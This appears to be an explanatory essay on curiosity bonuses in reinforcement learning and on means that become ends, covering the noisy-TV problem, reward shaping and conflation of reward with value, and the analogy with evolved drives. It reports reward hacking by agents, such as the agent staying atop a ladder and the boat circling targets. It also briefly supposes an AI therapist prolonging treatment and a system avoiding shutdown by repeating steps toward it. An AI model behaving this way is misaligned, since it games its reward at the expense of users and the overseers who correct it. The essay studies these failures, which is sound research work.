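# Curiosity bonuses as a model of evolved drives and of means that become ends in AI systems

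## How a curiosity bonus works and how it can replace the task

A curiosity bonus is extra reward that a designer gives an artificial agent for novelty, surprise or learning, to encourage it to explore. Engineers use these bonuses in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The bonus often helps the agent with its task, but in some experiments the agent kept collecting the bonus at the expense of the task. We call this bonus capture.

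A game-playing program that neglects its score harms nobody, but these episodes are interesting for advanced AI because they resemble something that happened in evolution. Natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, yet the animals it produced seek food, sex and novelty even when no descendants will result. Designers of AI systems also reward means in the hope of getting the ends they want. How close the resemblance is depends on how the bonus works.

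### Rewards, and what happens when they are rare

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent interacting with an environment. At each step, the agent picks an action and receives an observation from the environment. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which maps the current state to an action or to a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward.

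Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones. The discounted return is the sum

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1, as in the definition in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025). With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 350 steps ahead adds only about 0.03 to the return; with γ at 0.999 it adds about 0.70. The value function gives the return to expect from a particular state if the agent follows its policy from there on, which is the definition in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Many training methods estimate these values from the rewards the agent has met so far, and shift the policy towards actions that lead to higher ones.

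All of this requires the agent to receive some reward. The task reward, which expresses what the designer wants done, is often zero almost everywhere. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, put an agent in a maze of nine rooms built on the video game Doom. It received 1 point for finding a vest and nothing for anything else, and each attempt lasted at most 2,100 steps. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest by the best route, the standard algorithm never learned to find it. An agent that never reaches the vest scores zero whatever it does, so training has no basis for favoring one action over another. With a curiosity bonus added, the same algorithm reached the vest every time. From a start 350 steps away, it still achieved a perfect score in two of three runs (reported as 66%).

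Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game long used to test exploration, poses the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent pressing buttons at random picks up the key in the first room once in a few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once in a few million.

### Four ways to pay for novelty

The designer's remedy is to train the agent on a sum:

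reward in training = task reward + λ × curiosity bonus

The bonus weight λ sets how much the bonus counts relative to the task reward. The theory does not determine its value. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) gave the task reward a weight of 1 and the bonus a weight of 0.01 in five Atari games with rare rewards, without any tuning. The bonus raised the score in four of the games.

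The designer relies on the bonus fading. Once the agent has seen a room often enough, it gets no more bonus there and does better to move on. If all goes well, it eventually stumbles on the task reward, which does not fade, and the bonus is no longer needed. Whether the bonus fades depends on how the designer measures novelty.

The oldest measure counts visits. The bonus for a state might be 1/√N, where N is the number of visits, so the hundredth visit earns a tenth of the bonus for the first. Raw counts are useless in a game with millions of possible screens, because almost every screen is new. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) instead derives a "pseudo-count" from a model that assigns each screen a probability. If ρ is a screen's probability before the agent sees it once more and ρ′ is its probability afterwards, the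 pseudo-count is ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ). A screen whose probability goes from 1 in 100 to 2 in 101 gets a count of exactly 1. A screen whose probability hardly changes gets a large count, because the model has already been trained on many similar screens. An agent with this bonus explored 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. Counting can still fail on noise such as static, which never repeats, so a count over raw images may treat every frame as a first visit.

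A second measure is prediction error. The agent carries a model that predicts what it will observe next, and the bonus is the size of the model's error. The bonus shrinks as places become familiar and predictable, but random events keep producing it, since no amount of practice improves the prediction of a coin toss. Pathak and colleagues gave the example of leaves moving in a breeze, which a model that predicts pixels will always get wrong. They therefore had the model predict only a summary of the picture. To get this summary, they trained a network to guess which action the agent had taken between two successive pictures, and used the features it learned. Leaves don't help the network guess the action, so training doesn't push the features to include them. When Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise, the agent with these features still found the vest every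 time.

Random network distillation changes what the model has to predict. The designer creates a neural network with random settings and freezes it. A second network learns to reproduce the frozen network's output on whatever the agent observes, and the bonus is the remaining difference between their outputs. The difference is small on observations like those the second network has trained on and large on unfamiliar ones. Because the frozen network always gives the same output for the same input, the second network can learn to match it, and a coin toss produces little further bonus once the agent has seen it land both ways. But the bonus can stay large if noise makes each observation new, as static does.

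Finally, a bonus can reward learning progress, the reduction in the model's error. In the notation of Bellemare and colleagues, if eₙ is the model's error on some event before a new piece of evidence and eₙ₊₁ is the error after it, the bonus is eₙ − eₙ₊₁. The average bonus for noise is zero, because evidence about noise does not reduce the error. This is the right measure in principle, but Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no computationally feasible way to calculate it, and the distillation paper a year later still described such methods as computationally demanding and hard to scale.

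### The noisy television

Researchers had long illustrated the weakness of prediction error with a thought experiment about a television that shows static. "Noisy TV" now refers to any endlessly unpredictable source that keeps triggering a surprise-based bonus though the agent can learn nothing from it. Burda and colleagues had not noticed the problem in their experiments on games, so in the large-scale study, in 2018, they built a noisy TV in a maze they had already used. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. It started in the room furthest from the goal and received 1 point for reaching the goal. The agent had never found the goal in any trial with the task reward alone, but with a curiosity bonus it typically learned to reach it every time.

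They put a television in this maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. They based the agent's predictions on either the action-guessing features of Pathak and colleagues or features from a network with frozen random settings. The random features summarize the picture for an ordinary prediction-error bonus. This differs from random network distillation, where the thing to predict is the frozen network's output on the present picture. Learning slowed drastically with the television in the maze, but agents that trained for long enough sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

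The action-guessing features had worked despite white noise a year earlier, and the remote control probably explains their trouble here. White noise is unrelated to the agent's actions, whereas a change of channel is strong evidence that the agent has just pressed the button. Training therefore favors features that represent the television, even though the next channel remains unpredictable.

Even a small bonus can outweigh a goal. Suppose the television gives a bonus of b at every step and never fades, γ is 0.99, and the goal is 350 steps away, gives 1 point once and ends the attempt. Staying at the television forever is worth λb/(1 − γ), or 100λb. Walking to the goal is worth about 0.03, ignoring any bonus on the way, so staying is worth more whenever λb exceeds about 0.0003. More training would then only reinforce staying, because it is the better policy under the reward the designer specified.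 Shaping theory, the study of which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged, covers the general case. The late recoveries in the real maze suggest that the goal was sometimes worth more than the television there, once the agent had found it.

In the distillation paper, Burda and colleagues found the same problem without adding a contrived hazard like the television with a remote control. They trained an agent with a prediction-error bonus on a version of Montezuma's Revenge that occasionally repeats the agent's last action at random, and the trained agent went back and forth between two rooms. Near a doorway, the random repeats make it impossible to predict whether one more step will carry the agent across, so the doorway works as a noisy TV. The agent averaged 400 points. The same learning algorithm averaged 2,497 without any bonus and 8,152 with random network distillation.

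The comparison between the two bonuses is fair because the experimenters changed only what the network had to predict. The lead over the agent without a bonus is weaker evidence for distillation in particular. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), the older pseudo-count did as well on this game as more recent bonuses when all of them ran on the same underlying agent, although that test left out some techniques that had mattered to distillation's original result. Prediction error can also help in some games, such as the Atari game Venture, where it raised the average score from 0 to 1,712.

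Random network distillation also led to odd behaviour that was not caused by randomness. Once the agent had collected the task rewards it could reliably get, it often settled into jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments are hard to reach and therefore stay rare in the agent's experience, so the agent keeps receiving a curiosity bonus for them.

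### Bonuses that subtract the noise

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026), an April workshop paper, is a recent attempt to solve the noise problem. The method trains a second, smaller network, the critic, to estimate how much prediction error will remain in a place once the model has learned all it can. The bonus is the present error minus that estimate. At a noisy TV, the error soon matches the estimate and the bonus falls to about zero, but the bonus stays positive where the model still has more to learn.

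They tested it in a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The agent starts on the right side of the border and takes 35,000 steps. Its model learns to predict the patterns as it moves. The table gives the model's final error on the left half, averaged over five runs (lower is better), and the share of the last 5,000 steps that the agent spent in that half.

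| What the agent explores by | Final error | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.858 | 70.9% |
| Random network distillation on the agent's position | 2.220 | 52.8% |
| Random movement, no bonus | 2.348 | 42.6% |
| Learning progress over one step | 2.939 | 32.2% |
| Visit counts | 5.588 | 58.7% |
| Random network distillation on the pixels | 6.842 | 1.3% |
| Prediction error | 7.114 | about 0% |

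Prediction error fails completely, as expected from theory. The two distillation rows show that the method depends heavily on the input the designer chooses. Given the agent's position, it behaves like a soft visit count, but given the pixels, it keeps rewarding the agent for static. Learning progress does worse than random movement because a single update gives a very noisy estimate of how much the model has improved. The result for visit counts is harder to understand. Bhaskara and Wang attribute it to time wasted on noisy cells, but the counting agent spent more of the final stretch in the learnable half than the random agent did, and its model was still far worse.

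Random movement is a strong competitor in a grid without walls, as the two authors point out, and they have not yet tried the method on anything as rich as an Atari game. A more important limit here is that the experiment has no task. It measures only how well a model learns its surroundings. A bonus could achieve that perfectly while drawing an agent away from its work, because the world is full of things it can learn that have no bearing on the task. Subtracting the noise solves the noisy TV problem, but the experiment does not show whether an agent would neglect its task to study a large library that it could learn.

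### Means and ends

A terminal goal is something a person wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something they want because it helps bring about something else. When a woman takes the bus across town to see her sister, the visit is a terminal goal and the bus ride is an instrumental one. If her sister turns up at the door, the woman has no reason to take the bus and stays at home, but a bus enthusiast who wanted the ride for its own sake would still go.

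The designer of a reinforcement learning agent wants exploration as a means to better performance on the task. But the agent trains on a sum that includes λ times the novelty bonus at every step, whether or not its discoveries help with the task, so it is rewarded for novelty as if novelty were an end in itself. This does not imply that the agent has novelty as a terminal goal, or that a small game-playing network has goals in anything like the ordinary sense.

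Three questions remain. The first is how good the analogy with evolution is, and whether a bonus that an engineer writes into a reward relates to the task as hunger or human curiosity relates to leaving descendants. The second is how to classify bonus capture. It might be reward hacking, in which an agent scores high on the reward as written but fails to do what the designer intended, or goal misgeneralization, in which the training reward was right but the agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. A designer who worries about capture can leave the bonus out, so the third question is whether a learned system could come to want novelty for its own sake without anyone building in that drive.

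## Why rewarding a means can defeat the end

A curiosity bonus led some of the agents above to the task reward, while others pursued the bonus instead. The outcome depends on how large the bonus is, how long it lasts and what the agent loses by finishing its task. In a simple enough setting, a little algebra is enough to determine the outcome exactly.

### When a steady bonus outweighs a goal

In a simple example, an agent can reach its goal by walking for 100 steps. Reaching the goal gives a task reward of 1 and ends the episode (a single attempt at the task). The discount factor γ is 0.99. The agent also receives a curiosity bonus at every step, wherever it goes. This bonus never fades, and it equals 0.02 per step after being multiplied by the bonus weight λ.

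If the agent wanders forever, its return is 0.02/(1 − 0.99), or 2.0. If it walks to the goal, it collects bonuses worth 1.268 over 100 steps and then the goal reward, which discounting reduces to 0.366, for a total of about 1.63. An agent that maximizes its return therefore never goes to the goal. With a bonus of 0.005 per step, wandering is worth 0.5 and going to the goal about 0.68, so the agent maximizes its return by finishing the task.

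The same comparison works for any goal. Let G be the goal reward, n the number of steps it takes to get there and λb the weighted bonus per step. The two returns are:

wandering forever: λb/(1 − γ)

going to the goal: λb(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿG

Both policies earn the same bonus during the first n steps. After that, the wanderer collects further bonuses worth γⁿλb/(1 − γ), while the other agent collects γⁿG and stops. Dividing both amounts by γⁿ gives the condition under which the goal wins:

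G > λb/(1 − γ)

The right-hand side is the value of all the bonuses the agent gives up by finishing. The distance to the goal doesn't matter here, because the agent also earns the bonus on the way. In the noisy TV example, distance mattered because the agent earned nothing while walking to the goal, so a bonus much smaller than the 0.01 needed here was enough to keep it at the television.

Making the agent more patient makes the problem worse. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the value of a distant goal, but it increases the value of an endless bonus faster, so the largest harmless bonus falls from 0.01 to 0.001 per step. The bonus competes with the goal because reaching the goal ends the episode, which stops the bonus. If the agent could keep wandering afterwards, it would lose nothing by going to the goal and would always do better to collect that reward too.

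A fading bonus only delays the agent in reaching the goal, whereas a steady bonus of the same initial size would keep it from ever finishing. If the bonus starts at 0.02 and shrinks by 1% with every step, wandering forever is worth about 1.01 and going to the goal about 1.24. When the agent is right next to the goal, finishing now gives G, while waiting one more step gives λb + γG. Waiting is therefore better as long as λb is greater than (1 − γ)G, which is the earlier condition applied to the bonus at that moment. For a goal worth 1, the agent does best to wait about 69 steps, until the bonus has dropped below 0.01, and then finish.

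If new things keep appearing, however, the agent can keep its bonus near the starting level by moving to a new place whenever its current one becomes familiar.

These calculations identify the best policy under the summed reward, which an agent that has never found the goal will not have learned.

### The three-state problem

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025; final version published by the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy analyse the general problem. In their first example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case she would be happier with a healthier ice cream, but an assistant that treats her choice as a matter of taste will cook more vegetables.

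Their mathematical example has three states:

- a common state, with a reward of 0;
- an intermediate state, with a reward of −1;
- a goal state, with a large reward M.

In the common state, the agent can stay or try to move to the intermediate state, and each attempt succeeds with probability ε. In the intermediate state, it can stay or move to the goal. From the goal, it always returns to the common state. In the example of the woman who takes the bus to see her sister, the common state is the long stretch at home before the next trip, the intermediate state is the bus ride, and the goal is the visit.

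The person wants the highest average reward per step over the long run, without discounting. The best policy is to keep moving. Each round trip then takes 1/ε + 2 steps on average and earns M − 1, so the average reward is (M − 1)/(1/ε + 2). The worst policy is to go to the intermediate state and stay there, which earns −1 at every step.

Now the agent trains on a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the person wants. The proxy is correct except that it gives the intermediate state +1 because that state is useful. The table shows the averages for M = 20.

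| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the intermediate state | 1 | −1 |
| Keep moving, ε = 1/100 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Keep moving, ε = 1/15 | 1.24 | 1.12 |

With ε at 1/100, the agent gets almost five times as much proxy reward by staying put, even though this is the worst choice by the true reward. With ε at 1/15, the same proxy is harmless because the agent can get back to the goal soon enough. The proxy goes from harmless to harmful when the average wait in the common state is 19 steps.

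Marklund and colleagues call this kind of error conflation. Let r be the true reward and V\* the value function, which here measures how much reward above the long-run average the agent can expect from a state if it acts optimally. A proxy r̂ conflates reward and value if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV\*

for some positive number c, some constant k and some β greater than 0 and at most 1. The numbers c and k only rescale and shift the proxy, which makes no difference to the choice of policy. The degree of conflation, β, is the share of value in the mixture.

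With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, the true reward is 0 in the common state, −1 in the intermediate state and 20 in the goal state. Measured relative to the common state, their values are 0, 18.6 and 19.8. The intermediate state is worth nearly as much as the goal despite its negative reward, so adding a small share of V\* is enough to make that reward positive. The proxy in the table corresponds to a β of about 0.10.

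Theorem 1 in the paper covers even smaller degrees of conflation. For any minimum degree, however slight, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximizes the proxy has a true average reward of −1. The proof uses an ε below β/3 and an M above 9/β², which is 900 when β is 0.1, but the table shows that failure can begin at a much smaller M. Slight conflation does not ruin every environment, though. With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, a β below about 0.06 does no harm.

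According to Marklund and colleagues, two properties make an environment vulnerable. Some states give high reward but the agent cannot visit them often, and other states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average. Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem only for the three-state problem and leave a general version to future work.

### The agent on the ladder

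Marklund and colleagues focus mostly on reward functions that a program learns from human choices. In a common method, people compare short clips of behaviour, and the program looks for a reward function that explains their preferences by what happens within the clips. But people also consider where a clip is leading. They may prefer one that ends in front of an open door to one that ends in a corner, even though nothing good has happened in either yet. If each comparison covers a single step and people judge this way, the learned reward equals the value function up to a constant, so β is 1. In the three-state problem with ε at 1/15, the agent then gets stuck for any M above about 1.08. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

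*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, describes a real case in which agents were trained on learned reward functions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward function gave a high reward for being at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. It could collect the goal's reward only once, but it could keep collecting the ladder's reward for as long as it stayed on the top rung. In another game, Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a suspect's window and rarely jumped up to catch him.

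These agents had a reward function that nobody was correcting any more. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the human feedback. When people kept giving feedback during training, the problem did not persist, presumably because they stopped preferring clips of an agent standing on a ladder after watching it do so for long enough.

Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. Therapists ask such patients to resist a compulsion, first for a minute or so and later for longer. A learned reward might favour the short abstentions because they lead towards a cure. Since a cured patient no longer needs therapy, the system would earn more reward by having the patient repeat short abstentions forever. Similarly, if somebody wants a system shut down and it earns reward for steps towards shutdown,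 it could earn more by staying on and repeating those steps. Neither example comes from an experiment, and a provider would probably notice the therapist's behaviour and fix it. Marklund and colleagues reply that the system might then get stuck on another intermediate goal.

### The circling bicycle and the bonus that cancels

Designers made the same mistake when writing rewards by hand, long before they used rewards learned from people. In a boat-racing game that Amodei and Clark described in 2016, the agent earned reward for hitting targets along the course. It drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing a lap.

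An older example comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a numerical example. An agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal, with no discounting. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. The agent can now step forwards for +2 and backwards for −1, gaining 1 point each time it repeats the pair. After enough repetitions it has earned more than the goal could give it, and nothing forces it to stop.

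The repair is to charge the agent 3 points for each step back. A forward and a backward step then cost 2 points together, exactly as they did before the designer added anything. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general method called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might express how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

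F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any path, the potential of each state after the first is added once and subtracted once in the discounted sum, so it cancels. If the agent continues forever and the potentials are bounded, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This total is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies does not change. If episodes end, the designer also has to give the final state a fixed potential, usually zero, or the agent could gain extra reward by ending in one state rather than another.

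Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any extra reward that depends on the transition and lacks this form changes the best policy in some environments. A designer who uses another form therefore needs to know more about the environment to be sure the best policy stays the same.

Potential-based shaping still influences learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that for several algorithms it has the same effect as using the potentials as the agent's initial value estimates. The agent begins with the designer's opinion about which states are promising and revises it with experience. A designer would want an agent to treat a means this way, pursuing it only while it seems to lead to the end.

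By contrast, an ordinary curiosity bonus rewards the agent for arriving somewhere novel and deducts nothing when it leaves. The original guarantee also assumes that the potential stays fixed, whereas novelty diminishes during training, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

### Bonuses for what the agent knows

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) extends the theory to bonuses that depend on the agent's whole history. In a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), the state includes the agent's current situation and everything it has observed so far. Learning something therefore moves the agent to a different state, so exploring well becomes a planning problem.

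They illustrate this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food around, but 10% of the time there is something better on a neighbouring bush. The caterpillar can eat where it is or use energy to check the bush. Looking changes what it knows, and the best plan takes into account that it can come back if the bush is empty.

The value of a state in this framework has two parts. One is the value of information, which is how much more return an optimal agent can expect because of what it has observed than it would expect from its initial beliefs. The other is the value of the agent's situation judged by those initial beliefs alone. Exploring an empty part of a maze has positive value of information because it narrows the search. Watching a noisy TV has none if nothing on the screen can help the agent earn more reward.

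Lidayan and colleagues interpret a curiosity bonus as a rough signal of the value of information. Designers add it because common learning algorithms do not take this value into account. The bonus misleads the agent when it tracks this value badly, and if it is much too large, it can do harm even when it tracks something useful.

The paper then shows which bonuses leave the best behaviour unchanged. Let φ(h) be a potential that depends on the agent's history h. As in ordinary shaping, the bonus at each step is γ times the new potential, minus the old potential. Bonuses of this form never change which learning algorithm is best across a range of possible environments, and they are the only kind for which this always holds. The result applies to a designer who is searching for a good learning algorithm, which is known as meta-learning.

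In ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy for one environment, they prove a weaker guarantee if the potential also has an upper limit and never falls during training. In a finite world, the number of different states the agent has ever visited meets both conditions. Within an episode, the bonuses cancel except for the potentials at the beginning and the end. Because the potential never falls and has a limit, it eventually almost stops changing, and from then on no policy can gain more than a tiny advantage from the bonus. The best policy for the sum of task reward and bonus is then almost as good at the task as any policy can be. The fading bonus in the first example is a special case, because the total amount of novelty available is finite.

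Their test on Mountain Car compares three ways of rewarding a car for its distance from the bottom of a valley. The car is too weak to drive straight up to the flag, so it has to gain speed by first climbing the opposite slope. It loses 1 point per step until it reaches the flag or 200 steps have passed. When the experimenters rewarded the distance directly, the car got further up the slopes early in training but eventually learned to avoid the flag, because reaching it would have ended the extra reward. When they used the distance as an ordinary potential, the car no longer had a reason to avoid the flag, but it learned no faster than it did with no added reward. When they used the greatest distance the car had reached so far in training, slightly smoothed, as a potential on its history, the car learned to reach the flag sooner and did not avoid it.

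They also describe how to convert the prediction-error bonus of Pathak and colleagues. One part of the new bonus is an ordinary potential based on how badly a fixed model predicts each state, so it attracts the agent to unfamiliar places. The other part rises with the best accuracy that the agent's own model has achieved so far on a fixed set of examples. The fixed model may always predict a noisy TV badly, but the agent can't gain by staying there because the potential cancels out. Watching static also can't improve the agent's accuracy indefinitely. The designer has to work out the conversion by hand for each bonus.

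A guarantee about the best policy is of little use if the agent never finds that policy. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three earlier methods that guarantee that adding a bonus won't change which policies are best. One subtracts all the accumulated bonuses at the end of each episode, another subtracts each bonus after a set delay, and the third steadily reduces the bonus to zero before training ends. In Montezuma's Revenge, none of them did better than plain random network distillation, which has no such guarantee. Lidayan and colleagues object to cancelling the bonuses at the end of an episode because what the agent has learned does not become worthless then.

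Forbes and colleagues propose a method that changes the bonus only when it would reverse the agent's preference between a good action and a worse one. In their experiments, it did better than plain distillation on this game. But the method relies on the agent's own estimates of the task reward and bonus each choice will bring. Those estimates can be badly wrong early in training, when the agent has seen little or no task reward.

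### How well a curiosity bonus fits the definition of conflation

Marklund and colleagues mention that designers who write rewards by hand often reward means as well as ends, but their analysis is about learned rewards, and they do not apply it to curiosity. Taken literally, their definition does not fit a curiosity bonus. It would require the bonus to be proportional to V\* wherever the task reward is zero, but an unexplored dead end can earn the agent as much bonus as an unexplored corridor that leads to the goal. The bonus for a place also changes as the agent explores it, whereas the definition compares fixed functions of the state. Most importantly, V\* is the value of a state to an agent that already acts optimally, and because such an agent has nothing left to learn, novelty adds nothing to V\*.

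Curiosity bonuses fit the idea of conflation better if the state includes what the agent knows, as in a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP). The value of a state then includes the value of information, so a bonus that tracks the value of information adds part of the state's value to the reward. This is conflation in a looser sense than Marklund and colleagues' exact definition. They expect that definition to be too strict for real settings but have not yet worked out a weaker one.

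The noisy TV does not fit even the looser sense, because the agent gains nothing of value by watching it. The ladder does lead to the key, so climbing it is a useful means, but the agent can keep collecting the reward for climbing without going any further. A better measure of novelty helps with the TV, but it would not stop the agent from staying on the ladder.

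## The analogy between a designer's bonus and the drives evolution built

People can behave like the agent that stayed at the top of the ladder. They like sweet food because sugar helped their ancestors survive, and they still like it after they have eaten too much. Writers on AI safety often make this comparison, and some base a prediction on it.

The argument has five premises:

1. Natural selection favours fitness, an organism's success in leaving descendants.
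2. Selection raised fitness by installing innate drives, such as hunger, that led to fitness in ancestral conditions. An innate drive is a source of reward that a learner has before it learns anything.
3. Organisms pursue food, sex and the other objects of these drives for their own sake.
4. When conditions change, the drives can lead away from fitness, and organisms keep following the drives.
5. A designer who adds a curiosity bonus does the same thing as selection, because the bonus rewards novelty on the grounds that novelty usually leads to the task reward.

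The conclusion is that an agent trained with a curiosity bonus will probably pursue novelty to the detriment of its task in some conditions. The first four premises concern biology. The critics discussed below dispute the step from biology to AI and mostly do not challenge those premises.

### Why selection installed drives

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the biological part of the argument well known among AI safety researchers with two essays in 2007. *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* takes its title from a remark by John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology. Fifty thousand years ago, taste buds led people to sugar and fat, which were scarce and badly needed. The same taste buds now lead people to ice cream, which has more sugar, fat and salt than anything their ancestors ate. Yudkowsky writes that nobody who was deliberately trying to spread their genes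 would eat a cookie unless they were starving.

Tooby and Cosmides, quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, explain that selection cannot "see" an individual in a specific situation and fit its behaviour to that situation. Selection kept the genes that had worked in the past, and those genes build the same tongue whether food is scarce or plentiful. A liking for sugar is therefore a proxy motive. It evolved because it usually served another end, and people act on it whether or not it still does.

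Yudkowsky also compares the taste bud to a screwdriver. The screwdriver's designer wanted it to turn screws, but this purpose is a fact about the designer's mind, and a Phillips screwdriver doesn't change shape when somebody tries it on a flat-head screw. Similarly, the designer's reason for adding a curiosity bonus appears nowhere in the reward function, and training adjusts the agent to the reward it receives.

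In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky considers why selection didn't produce organisms that simply want descendants. Such an organism would need no hunger. It would eat because it knew that starving animals don't reproduce, and it would give up sweets once they became harmful. He thinks this design is possible in principle, but for most of evolutionary history no brain could have used it. An animal can't work out that the fat it eats in autumn will help it survive the winter and mate in spring, but it can learn quickly from the immediate reward of tasting fat. When humans later evolved the ability to plan far ahead, they used it to get more of what they already found rewarding.

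According to an essay in Asterisk on the neuroscience of reward, an animal that could learn only from survival and reproduction would be dead, or would have failed to mate, before it could learn from the result. Animals therefore get intermediate rewards, including for play and exploration, which teach skills they will need later. Designers training AI systems on Montezuma's Revenge face the same difficulty.

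Yudkowsky applies his account to curiosity too. A perfect planner would investigate without a specific reason if it knew that doing so often proves useful. Humans investigate without knowing this, because ancestors who were curious in certain ways left more descendants. Lidayan and colleagues explained curiosity bonuses in nearly the same way, as a rough substitute for the value of information. This supports the fifth premise well, since in both cases the drive makes up for something the learner can't work out for itself.

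### A search that could have chosen fitness

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) simulated how evolution might select drives. They separated the fitness measure, which scores an agent's whole life, from the reward function, which the agent learns from while it lives. They tried thousands of reward functions. For each one, they let agents learn in a range of environments and recorded their average fitness. The candidates included rewards for fitness alone, so the search could have selected one of those.

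The agents' world was a 6-by-6 grid, divided by walls into four connected rooms. In one experiment, food was always in one corner and water in another, and the corners differed between environments. Eating stopped the agent's hunger for one step, which added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after a drink thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The agents lived for 75,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, which could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty.

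Many of these did better than the best reward for fitness alone, and every one that did penalized thirst. The best reward function gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Only a narrow range of penalties worked well. Some reward functions rewarded agents so much for not being thirsty that they drank far more and didn't eat often enough. This is the same failure as bonus capture, with water in place of novelty. The search rejected those reward functions because their agents had low fitness.

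The other experiment is closer to curiosity. Two of the corners each have a box, and a closed box always contains food. When the agent opens a box, it has one step to eat before the food escapes. An open box closes again with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Fitness is the number of times the agent eats. In one version, the agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes held no food during the first half, so nothing an agent did in that time could raise its fitness.

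The search covered 54,000 reward functions, and the best one for this version favoured opening boxes. A hungry agent received −0.01 when a box was half open, just after the agent opened it, and −0.05 otherwise. These agents spent the first half of their lives running between the boxes and opening them. When food appeared, they began to eat at nearly their full rate straight away, while agents rewarded only for fitness still had to learn that opening a box leads to food. Again, some other reward functions made agents open the boxes even more often, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

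In 2010, the three researchers and Jonathan Sorg published *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*, which repeats the box experiment and adds one in which the search could choose a reward for novelty. In the new experiment, a bird lives in a 3 by 3 grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one. The bird can't see the worm until it reaches the worm's location. Once the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms the bird eats in 10,000 steps.

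The reward in this experiment has two parts:

reward = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation, so the second part is larger for actions it has not taken recently. The table shows the average number of worms over 200 sampled environments.

| Reward | β₁ (eating) | β₂ (novelty) | Worms eaten |
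|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| Best found by the search | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

A bird rewarded only for eating usually gets stuck. It plans with a model in which its current observations determine what will happen next, so it expects food where it found food before and doesn't look elsewhere. The best reward gives novelty almost seven times the weight of eating, and with it the bird finds a worm about every 24 steps.

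Novelty then provides nearly all of the bird's reward. If the bird typically goes at least ten steps before it repeats an action in the same situation, it collects more than 20 points for novelty between worms and 0.147 for each worm. Yet it eats far more than a bird rewarded only for food. A large bonus does no harm as long as the agent has to explore to succeed at its task.

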